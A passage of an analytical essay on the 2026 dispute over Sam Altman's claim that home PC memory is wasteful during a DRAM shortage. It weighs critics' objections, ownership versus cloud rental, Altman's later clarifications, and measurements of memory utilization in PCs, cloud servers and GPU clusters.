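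McKay charged that Altman wants memory to go to data centers because OpenAI makes its money there. Closed-source data centers are the company's "bread and butter", he wrote, and it plans to spend $750 billion on infrastructure through 2030. He presumed that Altman dreams of a world where anybody who wants to write a document or play a game pays an OpenAI agent in a data center to do it. Andrew Freedman, who wrote the Tom's Hardware story that others followed, opened it with a similar criticism, writing that OpenAI has data centers full of memory but the 32 GB in a desktop is seemingly the problem.

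McKay is right about where OpenAI's money comes from. The company earns most of its revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions and from developers who pay to use its models, and customers can reach its main models only through data centers. In August 2025, Altman told a group of reporters, "We're profitable on inference", meaning the work of answering users' questions. He added that OpenAI would be very profitable if it did not have to pay for training. The programmer Simon Willison copied the inference remark onto his blog.

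So OpenAI could gain in two ways if PC owners acted on his view. Its own purchases might cost a little less, because fewer of them would be bidding for memory. And people who cannot run a good model at home are more likely to pay for ChatGPT.

The second gain is less certain than it looks, because many ChatGPT users pay nothing. When one of these users switches to a local model, OpenAI loses a possible subscriber but also saves the cost of answering that person's questions while computing capacity is short.

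OpenAI has also helped people run AI at home. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and the smaller one can run in 16 GB of memory. OpenAI probably would not have done this if it wanted to stamp out local AI. But the releases are little evidence of what Altman wanted in October 2026, because they came before memory became so scarce and OpenAI keeps its best models closed.

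Even if McKay is right about Altman's motive, that would not show that Altman's argument is false. A landlord has an interest in claiming that renting is cheaper than buying, but a tenant can still check the sums. Likewise, anyone can check how much memory 1,000 people save by sharing a model, and Yang and Armour's measurements of batching do not depend on Altman's honesty.

Altman gave no source for his 5% figure, and a low number suits OpenAI. That motive matters more because listeners have only his word for the figure, so it is reasonable to distrust it until somebody measures it. He also left out that the savings from sharing might go to whoever owns the servers.

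McKay concedes that he could accept centralized computing if everybody had access to it, so he disagrees with Altman about who should own the shared machines and what those owners may charge. The owner of a data center can pass on the savings from sharing through lower prices or keep them as profit.

Which of these happens depends partly on whether the model is open-weight or closed. Any company with suitable servers can rent out an open-weight model, so a host that charges far more than its costs will tend to lose customers to a cheaper one. Only the developer and its partners can offer a closed model, so customers who dislike the price have to settle for a different model. McKay's complaint therefore has more force against closed models than against shared memory.

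### Ownership

Some critics thought Altman wanted more than efficiency. Windows Central accuses him of an "aspiration to deprive you of ownership" in the summary of a Jez Corden story on its *Sam Altman* page. Altman expressed no such aspiration on Cheeky Pint, but he also didn't mention anything an owner has that a renter lacks.

Salomons (2026) had a direct stake, since he runs models at home with Ollama, a free program for local AI. In *memory leaks*, he argued that utopian ideals are "always a little suspect" when billionaires put them forward. Holwerda was more cheerful in asserting an owner's right to waste memory, joking about wasting most of his laptop's 64 GB "just because I can".

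Joking aside, owners of local models have several practical advantages, and some of these are worth more than others.

Privacy probably matters most, especially to a doctor with patient notes or a company with unreleased code. A cloud service has to receive the text to answer it, and a court can override the provider's promises to delete it. In May 2025, for instance, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others.

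Working offline is very useful to a few people, such as those on ships or with poor connections, but only occasionally useful to most others.

The benefit of low delay is easy to overstate for chatbots. A local model avoids the trip across the internet, but that trip usually takes only a fraction of a second, and home hardware then generates the answer more slowly than even a shared data-center processor. Delay matters far more in games. A game running at 60 frames a second draws a new frame every 17 milliseconds, and many players notice when the response to a button press arrives a few frames late. Gamers therefore have a better reason than chatbot users to keep their hardware at home, although Altman did not suggest moving games to data centers.

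Nobody can withdraw a model that its user has already downloaded. ChatGPT users had no such protection in August 2025. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it shut off all its previous models in ChatGPT, according to the technology site Futurism, and outraged people who had grown attached to the "warmer" GPT-4o. About a day later, Altman let paying subscribers use GPT-4o again. "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout", he told The Verge, and the newsletter Platformer reported that he had learned a lesson about cutting off models abruptly. But a provider can give generous notice and still withdraw the model.

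Nobody can raise the price of a model already on the user's disk. Altman has predicted that AI will move from subscriptions to utility billing, according to Windows Central, which presumably means that customers would pay for the amount they use, as with electricity. That could well be cheaper for somebody who asks a few questions a week and more expensive for somebody who runs agents all day. People who own their hardware avoid this risk, but they are exposed to memory prices whenever they build or repair a PC.

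Some of these advantages come from having the hardware at home, and others from having an open-weight model, wherever it runs. The table separates the two kinds.

| Arrangement | Text stays with the user | Works without internet | Provider cannot withdraw the model | Many people share one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on a PC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open-weight model on an office server | Within the office | Yes, in the office | Yes | Yes |
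| Open-weight model from a cloud host | No | No | Yes, users can change hosts | Yes |
| Closed model from its developer | No | No | No | Yes |

The office server does well on every measure, so people who value ownership can sometimes keep the savings from sharing. A single household saves much less because it has far fewer users.

Despite these advantages, owning can cost much more than renting. McKay doubted that the price of 32 GB of DDR5 would fall below $450 anytime soon. Suppose somebody buys that much to run the 30-billion-parameter model from the first section, which writes at most six tokens a second on such a PC. If the model is busy 5% of the time, or 438 hours a year, it writes about 9.5 million tokens. At $1 per million tokens, which would be expensive for a model this small, a cloud host would charge less than $10 a year. The memory would take about 47 years to pay for itself,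 even with free electricity.

A model that uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time might run ten times as fast. It would then generate 95 million tokens a year in the same hours, and the memory would pay for itself in just under five years. A cloud host would also charge for the text that the model reads, so the payback period would be shorter still. Many people would buy some of the memory for games or work anyway, so they should count only the extra memory as a cost of local AI. Somebody whose PC can already run the model would pay extra only for electricity.

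Altman's measure of waste leaves out these benefits. A spare tire is almost always in the trunk, but few drivers consider it wasteful, because they are paying to have it when they need it. An idle local model has some of the same value, because it is ready if the internet fails or a provider withdraws the rented model.

Altman's best defense is that he was talking about global allocation during a shortage. He can grant that each owner benefits and still say that the harm to others is too great, because if every household keeps its own copy of a model just in case, nobody else can use the memory holding those copies. That is a fair reply to people who would use a local model for recipes and homework. It is much weaker against a clinic that is not allowed to send its records to a cloud service, because no amount of shared memory would meet the clinic's needs.

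### Whose uses count

Salomons thought Altman had raised an interesting philosophical question, perhaps unintentionally. Altman's argument assumes that AI is good for society, Salomons wrote, but "we haven't yet agreed" that corporate AI models are. People are still debating the resources they consume, intellectual property and lost jobs. Giving these systems more memory, or all of it, at this point would skip that debate.

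It may seem that Altman must believe that an hour of AI service is worth more than an hour of gaming or office work. In fact his conclusion needs a much weaker assumption. The value that people get from a gigabyte of memory is roughly:

value = share of the time it is in use × value of an hour's use

If home memory is in use 5% of the time and data-center memory is in use all the time, a gigabyte creates more value at home only if an hour of home use is worth more than 20 times as much as an hour of data-center use. If the data-center memory is in use half the time, the threshold falls to 10 times. So Altman could agree that an hour of gaming is worth five times as much as an hour of AI and still prefer to put the memory in a data center.

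The threshold is higher still because data center users share memory. In the previous section's busy-hour example, the data center needs 1.8 GB for each person chatting, so the 32 GB in a gaming PC would serve about 18 people. One gamer's hour would then have to be worth more than an hour of chatbot use for all 18, even before counting the hours when the PC is off. The number of people would be much smaller for agents with long caches.

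This is a strong reply to someone who only thinks that games are more valuable than chatbots, but it does not answer Salomons, who doubts that the AI service does good on balance. If an average hour of the service does slight harm, by displacing jobs or copying work without payment, then keeping the memory busy around the clock multiplies that harm, just as it would multiply a benefit.

### What prices can show

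What people will pay for memory offers one way to compare its uses without settling what is good for society. The cloud companies bid high for memory during the shortage, which is evidence that they expected to earn a lot from it.

People kept buying memory for PCs at the higher prices, which is evidence that the market doesn't simply agree with Altman. Suppose a gamer and a cloud company each pay $450 for 32 GB and keep it for five years. If the gamer uses it 5% of the time, or 2,190 hours, it costs about 21 cents per hour of use. The cloud company uses it for all 43,800 hours, at about one cent per hour.

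The gamer presumably thinks an hour of use is worth at least 21 cents. The cloud company should keep buying until another 32 GB is no longer worth the price, and at that point it values an hour at about one cent. The gamer values an hour about 20 times as much, which offsets the idle time. So if everyone pays the same price, buyers have already taken low utilization into account. By this standard, the memory that gamers bought during the shortage went to the right buyers.

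The critics' case is less clear for memory that people bought when it was cheap. Somebody who paid $100 in 2024 might not pay $450 for it today. By keeping the memory, they give up what they could sell it for, but most people do not think of the parts in their PC as something to sell. Altman's argument is stronger for these owners, although their chips are also the hardest for a data center to obtain.

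Real memory buyers do not all pay the same price either. Large companies sign supply contracts months ahead, while gamers pay whatever the shop charges that week. And even a perfect market would leave out several things that matter here:

- **Wealth.** A student who cannot afford $450 for memory may need it more than the cloud company that can. In Pell (2026), in *RAM Altman Script Emails Sam Altman*, the complaint is that gamers pay more for hardware "while AI firms scoop up supply." That complaint is about who can afford memory, and a high bid does not answer it.
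- **Bets on the future.** OpenAI's $750 billion plan depends on what its backers think AI will earn in later years. If they are too optimistic, AI companies are paying more for memory than its use is worth.
- **Effects on other people.** The price of memory does not include the harms that Salomons lists. It also leaves out benefits that AI companies cannot charge for, such as a mathematical proof that anybody may use.
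- **Free services.** People who use ChatGPT without paying may get a lot out of it, and very little of that value appears in OpenAI's revenue.

Some of these make AI look better and some make it look worse, and there is no good way to add them up. Prices can show that a PC owner who pays the going rate is not obviously wasting memory, but neither prices nor utilization figures can show whether the world would be better off with more AI and fewer gaming PCs.

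Holwerda's "just because I can" is a different kind of objection, that owners do not have to justify how they use their property. Altman can accept this, since he never proposed taking anybody's memory. An owner can have the right to leave 64 GB idle and still be using it inefficiently.

### Musk's meme

Much of the backlash took the form of jokes. On November 1, 2026, Elon Musk posted "The people deserve to have their RAM too!" on X, which he owns. PC Format's *„Ludzie też zasługują na swój RAM!* (2026) reproduces the post and identifies the man in the attached picture as Hans Landa, the Nazi officer in Quentin Tarantino's *Inglourious Basterds*. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk mocks OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's claim* describes the officer as apparently hunting for people hiding sticks of DRAM.

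*Musk phản bác Altman, nói mọi người cũng cần có RAM* (2026), a story in the Vietnamese newspaper VnExpress, translates the caption, in which Landa asks whether his listeners are holding back the cloud's DRAM. It dates the post to November 2, presumably because of the time difference. Musk also put a laughing emoji on another meme, in which a PC owner wants Altman to know that he uses 64 GB of RAM to play *Roller Coaster Tycoon*, a game that runs on very modest hardware. Altman did not respond to Musk's comments, according to VnExpress.

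Musk is an unlikely defender of PC owners, because his AI company, xAI, is now part of SpaceX, which runs some of the world's largest AI data centers. VnExpress reports that Colossus 2, in Memphis, has about 550,000 Nvidia processors with an estimated 147 petabytes of memory, as much as 9 million laptops with 16 GB each. That estimate matches the HBM on the processors alone, at 186 GB for each of the 110,000 GB200s and 288 GB for each of the 440,000 GB300s. The machines' ordinary DRAM would be additional. SpaceX also has the older Colossus 1, with about 230,000 processors, which mainly runs Claude for OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

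SpaceX uses a lot of memory, so it would benefit, as OpenAI would, if PC owners bought less of it. Musk's joke goes against that business interest but fits his long feud with Altman. Musk left OpenAI in 2018 after failing to gain control of it, and later sued the company and lost.

### Parody software

Two programmers mocked the idea that PC owners could help. UploadYourRam.org, by a developer called TheZoq2, invites visitors to "donate" idle memory using "revolutionary RAM upload technology". They can give 2 GB, 4 GB ("Enough to save one LLM") or 16 GB, the "Hero tier". A picture of a sad Altman comes with the promise that a donation can make him happy again. The site's premise is that people feel guilty about memory they already have and cannot un-purchase. The serious point is that nobody can send spare memory to a data center over the internet.

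*Ram-Altman script emails Sam Altman about unused RAM* (Gasaitytė, 2026) describes Iain Kay's ram-altman, a working script that checks a Linux computer's memory every five minutes and can send Altman a daily email if more than 10% is available. On a PC with 32 GB, anything over 3.2 GB counts as waste, so most healthy computers would fail the test. "Available" is a technical term on Linux for an amount of memory, whereas Altman spoke of time.

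Kay parodies the tone of an official reprimand. The script rotates through eight subject lines, ten standard messages and six sign-offs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Spoof program monitors and emails your RAM usage to Sam Altman*. One of the subject lines is "You missed a spot", according to Pell. Kay said the project's memory accounting is serious but the emails aren't.

The script also has safeguards against annoying Altman too much. Pell reports that it does not include his email address, sends at most one message a day and has a mode that shows the email without sending it. Kay warns users not to remove the joke's limits, since thousands of messages could amount to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system until it stops working.

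## Altman's reply and what he took back

Altman's best-known reply to the backlash came five days after the interview and was partly a joke. By then Musk had posted his meme, and Moore (2026) had sided with him in *'The people deserve to have their RAM too!' Elon Musk mocks OpenAI*, which had the line "For once, Musk is right" under its headline. According to 新智元's *奥特曼，改名“内存曼* (2026), a Chinese account of the affair, people were also asking under every one of Altman's posts why he wanted their RAM.

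### The exchange on X

The exchange began under an unrelated post on X, in which Altman had written that humans should stay in control of AI's future. One user replied "Sam, come here" with a picture of a trap made from a propped-up cardboard box, with a trail of memory sticks leading into it. Another asked whether he could change his account name to "Ram Altman". Altman wrote "ok yeah" and did so, though his handle remained @sama. This account comes mostly from 凤凰网's *奥特曼回应内存分配言论争议* (2026), which relays a report by Business Insider.

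Altman probably posted the reply at about 9:08 p.m. on November 3 in California, which was just after midnight in New York and already the morning of November 4 in India. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Becomes ‘Ram Altman’ On X, Sparks Ramayana Memes* (2026) links to a post of his that is probably this reply, and the number X gives each post encodes when it went up. November 3 was also the night of the US midterm elections, which Altman spent defending his position on memory, according to خبرني's *ألتمان يغير اسم حسابه على إكس إلى Ram Altman* (2026), a story on a Jordanian news site.

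| Event | Pacific time | Eastern time | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's post | Nov 3, 9:08 p.m. | Nov 4, 12:08 a.m. | Nov 4, 10:38 a.m. |
| Free Press Journal updates its story on the new name | Nov 4, 3:54 a.m. | Nov 4, 6:54 a.m. | Nov 4, 5:24 p.m. |
| The old name is back | Nov 4, by 8 a.m. | Nov 4, by 11 a.m. | Nov 4, by 9:30 p.m. |

So "Ram Altman" probably lasted less than 11 hours. It isn't clear why he changed it back, and OpenAI declined to comment. Some of the coverage was out of date. *Sam Altman becomes 'Ram Altman' on X after backlash over RAM comments* (Bhardwaj, 2026) still described the new name as current an hour after Business Insider had found the old one restored. 新智元 reported on November 7 that he had changed his name "just now", but it also dated the interview to six days earlier, so the story was probably three days old.

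People in India joked that Altman was promoting a big-budget film of the *Ramayana*, the epic whose hero is Ram. The film was due out on November 5.

### His explanation

Altman also answered his critics seriously. He wrote that he was in favor of "tons of memory" for the world and that nobody should have to limit how much they install, GamesRadar+ reports. According to Free Press Journal, he added that he had long argued for a big increase in the world's memory production, and he was annoyed that people had taken him out of context. 凤凰网's story covers the trap, the new name and the return of the old one, but leaves out this explanation.

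Some evidence supports the claim that he had long wanted more production. In February 2024, Altman wrote on X that the world needed more AI infrastructure than people were planning to build, listing "fab capacity", meaning chip factories, first. In October 2025, OpenAI signed its letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, from the same month, names Samsung among the partners in what the interviewer called a massive buildout.

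HardverFokusz's *Sam Altman: Változtatni kell a memóriakezelésen* (2026), a story on a Hungarian hardware site, reports that Altman later said he had predicted a serious memory bottleneck a few years earlier. His claim is weaker evidence because he made it after the shortage had begun, and the story doesn't say when or on what occasion he made the prediction.

The 2024 post and the letters of intent were about chips for AI. They make it plausible that Altman had long wanted factories to produce more, but they don't show that he wanted this so people could fill their PCs with memory. The two aims can even conflict for a while. If production grows by a fifth and AI companies buy all of the increase, PC owners are no better off.

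TechRadar's *Sam Altman backpedals and says ‘I want you to have so much* called his solution to the memory crisis unconvincing, and asked whether he was clarifying his comments or "just trying to save face". Making more memory quickly would solve the problem, but memory makers cannot expand that fast, and a factory that opens in a few years won't help somebody who needs a new PC this winter.

### The Semafor interview

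Altman returned to the subject in an interview with the news organization Semafor that gaming sites covered on November 17. He also said that the AI boom would be hard to imagine without the contribution of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and that investors were still very optimistic about AI while journalists were skeptical.

Altman thought DRAM prices had risen fivefold or even sevenfold since his prediction, which is about right for PC memory. 新智元 puts a 32 GB DDR5 kit at a little over $70 a year earlier and nearly $450 by the end of October, roughly a sixfold rise.

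On home computers, Altman said, "I think everybody should buy a lot of RAM," then immediately corrected this to "be able to buy a lot of RAM for their own computer". The first version contradicts what he said in October, because everybody buying a lot of memory during a shortage would make the shortage worse. The second is a wish that memory were cheap and plentiful enough for anyone who wants it, which nearly everybody shares. GamesRadar+ used the second version in its headline, which seems fair because it was his own correction. He also called home tinkering "great".

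He then defended part of the original remark. People had "misinterpreted" it, he said, but "there is a true part of it". If the shortage continues, "the optimal thing" would be to share memory and have it "working 100% of the time", instead of having it "sometimes off in someone's edge device". (An edge device is one in the user's hands, such as a phone or PC, as opposed to a server.)

He qualified this by saying that there are "other tradeoffs", such as people running AI at home, and that the optimal use of a limited supply "maybe is not the reason to make the decision".

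Reporters interpreted the interview differently. Bentley (2026), in *Sam Altman says he reckons people should have RAM, actually*, presented it as a reversal, weeks after Altman had seemed to say the opposite. GamesRadar+ described him as repeating and expanding the argument that started the backlash. Both have a point, because he talked about what he would like people to have and about the best use of the memory available.

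### October and November compared

The table goes by what the press quoted or paraphrased from each occasion.

| Claim | October 29 | November, on X | November, to Semafor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home memory is in use 5% of the time | Stated | Not repeated | No figure, only "sometimes off" |
| Having scarce memory in home computers is "quite terrible" | Stated | Not repeated | Softened to less than "optimal" |
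| Shared memory makes better use of a short supply | Stated | Not repeated | Repeated |
| The best use of the supply should decide where memory goes | Assumed | Not addressed | "Maybe" not |
| Running AI at home has value of its own | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Stated |
| People should be able to have plenty of memory | Not mentioned | Stated | Stated |
| The world should make much more memory | Not in the passage | Stated | Not reported |

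Altman neither withdrew the 5% figure nor gave a source for it. "Sometimes off" is much easier to defend, since it is true of every home computer, but it supports much less. An always-busy data center has a 20-fold advantage only if home memory is in use 5% of the time. If home memory is in use half the time, the advantage is twofold. "Sometimes off" fits both cases, so on its own it doesn't show which one Altman believes.

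He did add a number for the other side of the comparison, 100%, which he offered as an ideal. Real services fall short of it because demand drops at night. The servers' memory still holds the models at 3 a.m., but it does much less useful work.

Altman gave ground on whether the cloud should have priority for memory. He still thinks that sharing makes better use of scarce memory, and the arithmetic of batching supports him, but in November he said that efficiency might not settle the matter. He therefore took back the fourth of the five premises in his original argument, that memory should go where it will be in use the most, or at least stopped treating it as decisive.

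The press understated this concession. By listing home inference among the tradeoffs, Altman accepted that the comparison should include the benefits of having one's own model, which his measure of waste had left out. He did not say how much those benefits should count.

It is therefore unclear what Altman now thinks of someone who orders an extra 64 GB during the shortage to run a large model at home. His October remark suggests that this is a poor use of the world's memory, while his posts on X suggest that people should have as much as they want. He took a middle position with Semafor, that sharing would use the memory better but the person may still have good reasons to buy it. That position is much milder than "quite terrible", and most people could probably agree with it.

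Altman's wish for everyone to have plenty of memory adds to his October claim without withdrawing any of it, so TechRadar was wrong if it meant that this part of his reply was a retreat. The October claim depended on supply being short. Someone who calls lawn sprinklers a terrible use of water in a drought can later say that everyone should have plenty of water without changing their mind about sprinklers. The wish also doesn't answer people who disliked the original claim, because they objected to what he said about the shortage and he replied with what he would like after it.

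### Was he quoted out of context?

He was right about many of the headlines, but the missing context would not have changed his argument very much.

Altman claimed that memory in PCs is wasteful when supply is constrained, but the headlines in Tom's Hardware and Windows Central left out that condition. The complaint is strongest against the broader claim that it is wasteful even without a shortage. Free Press Journal reports that many PC owners thought he was suggesting they give up local memory in favor of cloud AI. The full passage shows that he was not suggesting this.

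Altman's complaint fails against the narrow reading of his remark, that buying memory for home AI is wasteful while supply is short. The context makes it clearer that he meant this, and he said much the same to Semafor. A critic like Salomons, who runs models on his own machine, had good reason to think the remark was about people like him.

Most of the angry gamers were somewhere between these two. They can take a little comfort from the full passage, since Altman probably didn't have them in mind, but his reasoning applied to their PCs too. The missing condition also made less practical difference than he implied. There was a shortage in October 2026, so for somebody with 32 GB in their desktop, "it is terrible during a shortage" meant the same as "it is terrible now."

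Missing context does not seem to have been the main problem, because at least two outlets had the context and objected anyway. TechRadar quoted Altman's words about the "supply constrained environment" in the same article that accused him of backpedaling. 新智元 explained that he had been answering people who expect home AI to make data centers less important, and quoted the remark with its condition. It found that the reasoning sounded fine, but objected to the timing, when many people could not afford memory, and to the speaker. It wrote that when one of the world's largest buyers of memory argues that memory is better off in the cloud, he sounds like a player who is also the referee.

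More context wouldn't answer the point about the referee, because that point concerns Altman's position, not his wording. He didn't address it in his posts on X or in anything that GamesRadar+ or HardverFokusz reported from the Semafor interview.

By mid-November Altman was saying he had been "misinterpreted", which is a fairer complaint than "out of context", especially as he admitted in the same answer that part of the remark was true. Even so, HardverFokusz soon reported his new statement without its qualifications. Its story opened by saying that Altman wanted fundamental changes in how people handle computer memory, and a heading above the Semafor material declared that the future belongs to shared resources. GamesRadar+ quotes him as describing sharing as optimal "whether or not we'll decide to do it".

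## What the 5% figure could measure

Altman never said what his 5% measures. Depending on the measure, the memory in one PC can be 5% or 75% in use, and data centers can look busy or half empty.

### Four meanings

HardverFokusz's *Sam Altman: A PC-k memóriája kihasználatlan* (2026) shows how easily the meanings get mixed up. Its summary reports that owners use 5% of their memory's *capacity*, while the story itself reports 5% of the *time*. For a PC with 32 GB of DDR5, the possible meanings come to very different things:

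| What 5% is a share of | What it would amount to |
|---|---|
| Hours when somebody is using the PC | 8.4 hours a week, or 72 minutes a day |
| Hours when the PC is running an AI model | 8.4 hours a week spent writing answers |
| Memory capacity | 1.6 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (how fast data can move) | About 4.5 GB a second out of 90 |

The first meaning fits Altman's words best, since he said "of the time" and was talking about people's own computers. The 5% figure is plausible for a home PC that somebody turns on for about an hour each evening, but it is much too low for many others. A PC used for a 40-hour job is in use 24% of the week, and one used for three hours of games every night is in use 12.5% of the time.

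An average over all PCs could still be low if many of them rarely run. GamesRadar+'s *If Sam Altman thinks gaming PCs only use RAM 5%* guessed that Altman had inactive or old computers in mind, not those of active gamers, but called his statement "dangerously inaccurate" either way. If one PC in five runs 40 hours a week and the other four are never turned on, though, the average is just under 5% of the time. But Altman was answering people who hope to run AI at home, and they would be unlikely to do it on a PC they never turn on.

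That context favors the second meaning, hours spent running AI. For chatting, 5% would be a high estimate. A 30-billion-parameter model on such a PC generates at most about six tokens a second, so a 300-token answer takes 50 seconds. It would take 86 questions a day to reach 5%, or 72 minutes, and someone who asks 20 would run the model for only 1.2% of the day. An agent running overnight could far exceed 5%.

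However, a PC that isn't running AI may still be in use. The owner can close the model and use the freed memory for a game or a browser.

Capacity and bandwidth fit the sentence badly. The 5% can't be a share of capacity on a PC that is on, because Windows alone takes up more than that. It could be a share of bandwidth, because a PC showing a document needs very little of the 90 GB a second, all of which a language model can use while it writes. But hardly anybody who says that memory is in use 5% of the time means that data moves through it at 5% of the top speed.

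### How an operating system uses spare memory

When a program reads a file from the SSD, the operating system keeps a copy in DRAM even after the program has finished with it. If anything needs the file again, the PC doesn't have to wait for the SSD. Windows also loads into DRAM parts of programs that it predicts the user will open soon.

Keeping these copies has almost no downside, because the operating system drops some of them as soon as a program needs the space, and the originals are still on the SSD. Windows and Linux therefore count most of this memory as "available", along with empty memory. A PC with 20 GB available may be using 15 GB of that for cached files. The ram-altman script, which warns when more than 10% is available, counts that cache as waste.

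So a high reading is often a good sign. *Why Windows 11 is always using so much RAM* (Espósito, 2026) tells readers not to be alarmed by it, and *Microsoft PC Manager can free RAM* (Huculak, 2026) explains that Windows "loves using available RAM". *Microsoft Says Windows 11 Now Keeps Up to 2GB More* (Schroth, 2026) reports that an October update lets Windows keep up to 2 GB more of the user's work in memory. Microsoft presents this as one of several changes that make PCs up to 20% more responsive, and PCs with 8 GB benefit most.

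Even an idle PC has most of its memory occupied. Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms that Windows 11 will be faster on 8GB RAM PCs* (2026) cites past Microsoft statements that, before the user opens anything, Windows 11 takes up close to 6 GB of 8 GB (about 75%) and more than 10 GB of 16 GB (about 63%).

These figures don't show that the PC needs that much memory. An idle PC does the same job whether it has 8 GB or 16 GB, so at least 4 GB of what the larger one holds must be optional. Caching more files also brings less and less benefit. The first few gigabytes hold files the owner opens every day, while the last 20 GB on a 64 GB machine may hold files that nobody will open again before the PC shuts down, but both count as occupied memory.

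Sleep mode is an extreme case. A sleeping laptop keeps its DRAM powered so it can wake quickly with everything still open. Its memory may be 70% occupied all night while the laptop does no work.

### Memory for the heaviest task

Average occupancy also doesn't show peak use, which people consider when they decide how much memory to buy. Somebody whose PC is on for 40 hours a week might need 28 GB for two hours of video editing and 10 GB the rest of the time. They need only about 11 GB on average, but with 16 GB installed, the operating system would spend those two hours moving data to the SSD and back.

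Some spare capacity is harder to justify. HP's *Navigate the global memory shortage with smarter planning and refresh strategies* describes companies that upgrade everybody's memory "just in case", without checking how much people use. Altman's argument applies most directly to these buyers. HP sells a service that checks memory use, so it has an interest in finding waste, but its account is plausible. At a discussion HP held with IT managers, one from a large software company said that 16 or 32 GB is fine for standard users, while employees who work with AI often need 128 GB to run models locally.

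Buyers can evidently manage with less when memory is expensive. Liu (2026) reports in *PC's with 64GB of RAM plummet 18% as memory prices soar* that adoption of 64 GB fell by 18% in a year among PCs running CPU-Z, a free program that identifies a computer's parts. This was the first time that memory capacity had fallen in CPU-Z's data. Some of the drop may come from a change in who runs the program, as with the Steam survey. If the drop is mostly real, many people who would once have bought 64 GB decided that they could manage with 32 GB.

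### Measurements of PCs

Surveys of PCs mostly measure how much memory is installed. Omnissa's *State of Digital Workspace 2026* (2026), which uses 2025 data from millions of workplace devices, reports average installed memory of 21 GB for Windows PCs and 28 GB for Macs. Omnissa, which sells software for managing such devices, recommends that companies track daily memory use.

Intel is closer to having the answer. It asks users of its driver-update tool for permission to collect data from their PCs, and says that over 6 million consumers send data daily, including data on RAM. *Power Consumption Patterns Using Telemetry Data* (Cheon, Pang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Intel and the University of California San Diego, uses a sample of 1 million of these machines to study the power that processors draw, not memory or hours of use.

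Their results still help a little. The typical American user's processor averaged 6.4 watts and the typical Chinese user's 11.7, and the gap was smaller, but still there, between users with similar chips. They concluded that power use depends more on what people do with a PC than on its hardware. Memory use probably varies between people too, so any single percentage for "everybody" is shaky. Only about 11% of users in either country counted as gamers, so gamers' indignation is not good evidence about the average PC either. The sample also leaves out people who never update a driver, who probably include the owners of the least-used machines.

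The 5% figure is a believable guess for a lightly used home PC, but it is not a measurement, and none of this shows whether it is correct.

### Ordinary servers

Altman wanted "maximum utilization in the cloud", and the record of ordinary cloud servers is mediocre. *Memtrade* (2021) analyzed activity logs from three companies' clusters, which are large groups of servers that work together:

| Cluster | Length of log | Share of memory in use |
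|---|---|---|
| Google | 29 days | Never above 50%, averaged by the hour |
| Alibaba | 36 hours | Never above 70% |
| Snowflake, a data company | 14 days | 20% on average |

In another cluster, with about 9,800 machines, memory use averaged around 70% on the busiest day and never passed 80%, according to *Scalable Infrastructure for Workload Characterization of Cluster Traces* (2022).

Part of the unused memory is spare capacity for busy moments, as in a PC. Another part is stranded, which means nobody can rent it because customers have already rented all of the server's processor cores. *Pond* (2022) measured this at Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In clusters where customers had rented 75% of the cores, 6% of the memory was stranded on average, and 25% in bad cases at busy times. Letting groups of 16 to 32 processors share some of their memory would reduce the memory Azure needs by about 10%.

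Researchers are still looking for ways to use idle cloud memory. *MemExchange* (2026) describes a system that lends customers' unused memory to other customers, including those on different servers. In an experiment with 200 customers that began with about half the memory in use, it raised utilization by about 50%. The starting level was part of the test's design, so it isn't evidence of how full real clouds are. But the research would have little point if cloud memory were already in use all the time.

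These logs are several years old, and memory was cheap then. At 2026 prices, cloud companies have a much stronger reason to fill the memory they own.

### AI processors

For AI, the more relevant memory is the HBM attached to the processors. *Harvest* (2026) collects measurements of how much of it is occupied. At a major cloud provider, a cluster used only for inference had 43% of this memory occupied on average over two weeks. The median was 29%, so a minority of processors with fuller memory raised the average. ByteDance reported 42% for its own processors, and 48% after it let different programs share them. Occupancy was much higher on Kalos, a cluster for developing language models, where half the processors used over 75% of their memory.

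University clusters can be even emptier. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) recorded activity on 319 processors at a university ten times a second over ten days in fall 2024. On average, 16% of the processors' memory was occupied and 29% of their computing units were active. Yet the median wait was nearly two hours for a job that needed one processor and two days for a job that needed several. Each job reserved whole processors, even if it used only a small part of one.

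This cluster is weak evidence about ChatGPT, because chemists and chemical engineers reserved 61% of the processor time and computer scientists only 5%. But it does show that hardware can sit idle even during a shortage. This happens in commercial clusters too. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) describes research at Alibaba in which idle processors were common but hard to use, for example because they were scattered across machines or other users had reserved them.

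Occupied memory is also a poor guide to useful work in data centers, since a model fills a server's memory even when nobody is asking it questions. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) examines processors that a running job holds while they do nothing. Anyone comparing figures therefore needs to know which quantity they describe, and *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) usefully separates three of them:

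- the share of time that the processor's cores are active
- the share of time that something is reading or writing the memory
- the amount of memory that programs have reserved

Even the first measure can overstate how much of a processor is in use, because Nvidia's standard monitoring tool counts a processor as active if any part of it is working. Sheinberg and colleagues point out that a job running on one of an A100's 108 computing units can show up as 100% utilization.

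None of these clusters belongs to OpenAI, whose servers may well be busier, since a popular chatbot gets a steadier stream of requests than a chemistry department does. But Altman gave no figure for OpenAI's servers, so the data-center side of his comparison is as unsupported as the home side.

### Comparing like with like

Altman compared the share of hours in use at home with an ideal of full use in the cloud. The table applies the same measure to home and cloud. The lower home figures are for a PC used 8.4 hours a week, and the higher ones are for a PC used 40 hours. The exceptions are the second row, which covers idle PCs with 16 and 8 GB of memory, and the last row, which covers AI alone.

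| Measure | Home PC | Data center | Data center's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the week switched on and in use | 5–24% | Nearly 100% | 4–20× |
| Share of memory occupied while on | 63–75% | 43% | None; the PC is ahead |
| Share of memory occupied, averaged over the week | 3–15% | 43% | 3–14× |
| AI work done, as a share of what the machine could do in a week | 1–5% | Up to 59% | Up to 12–50× |

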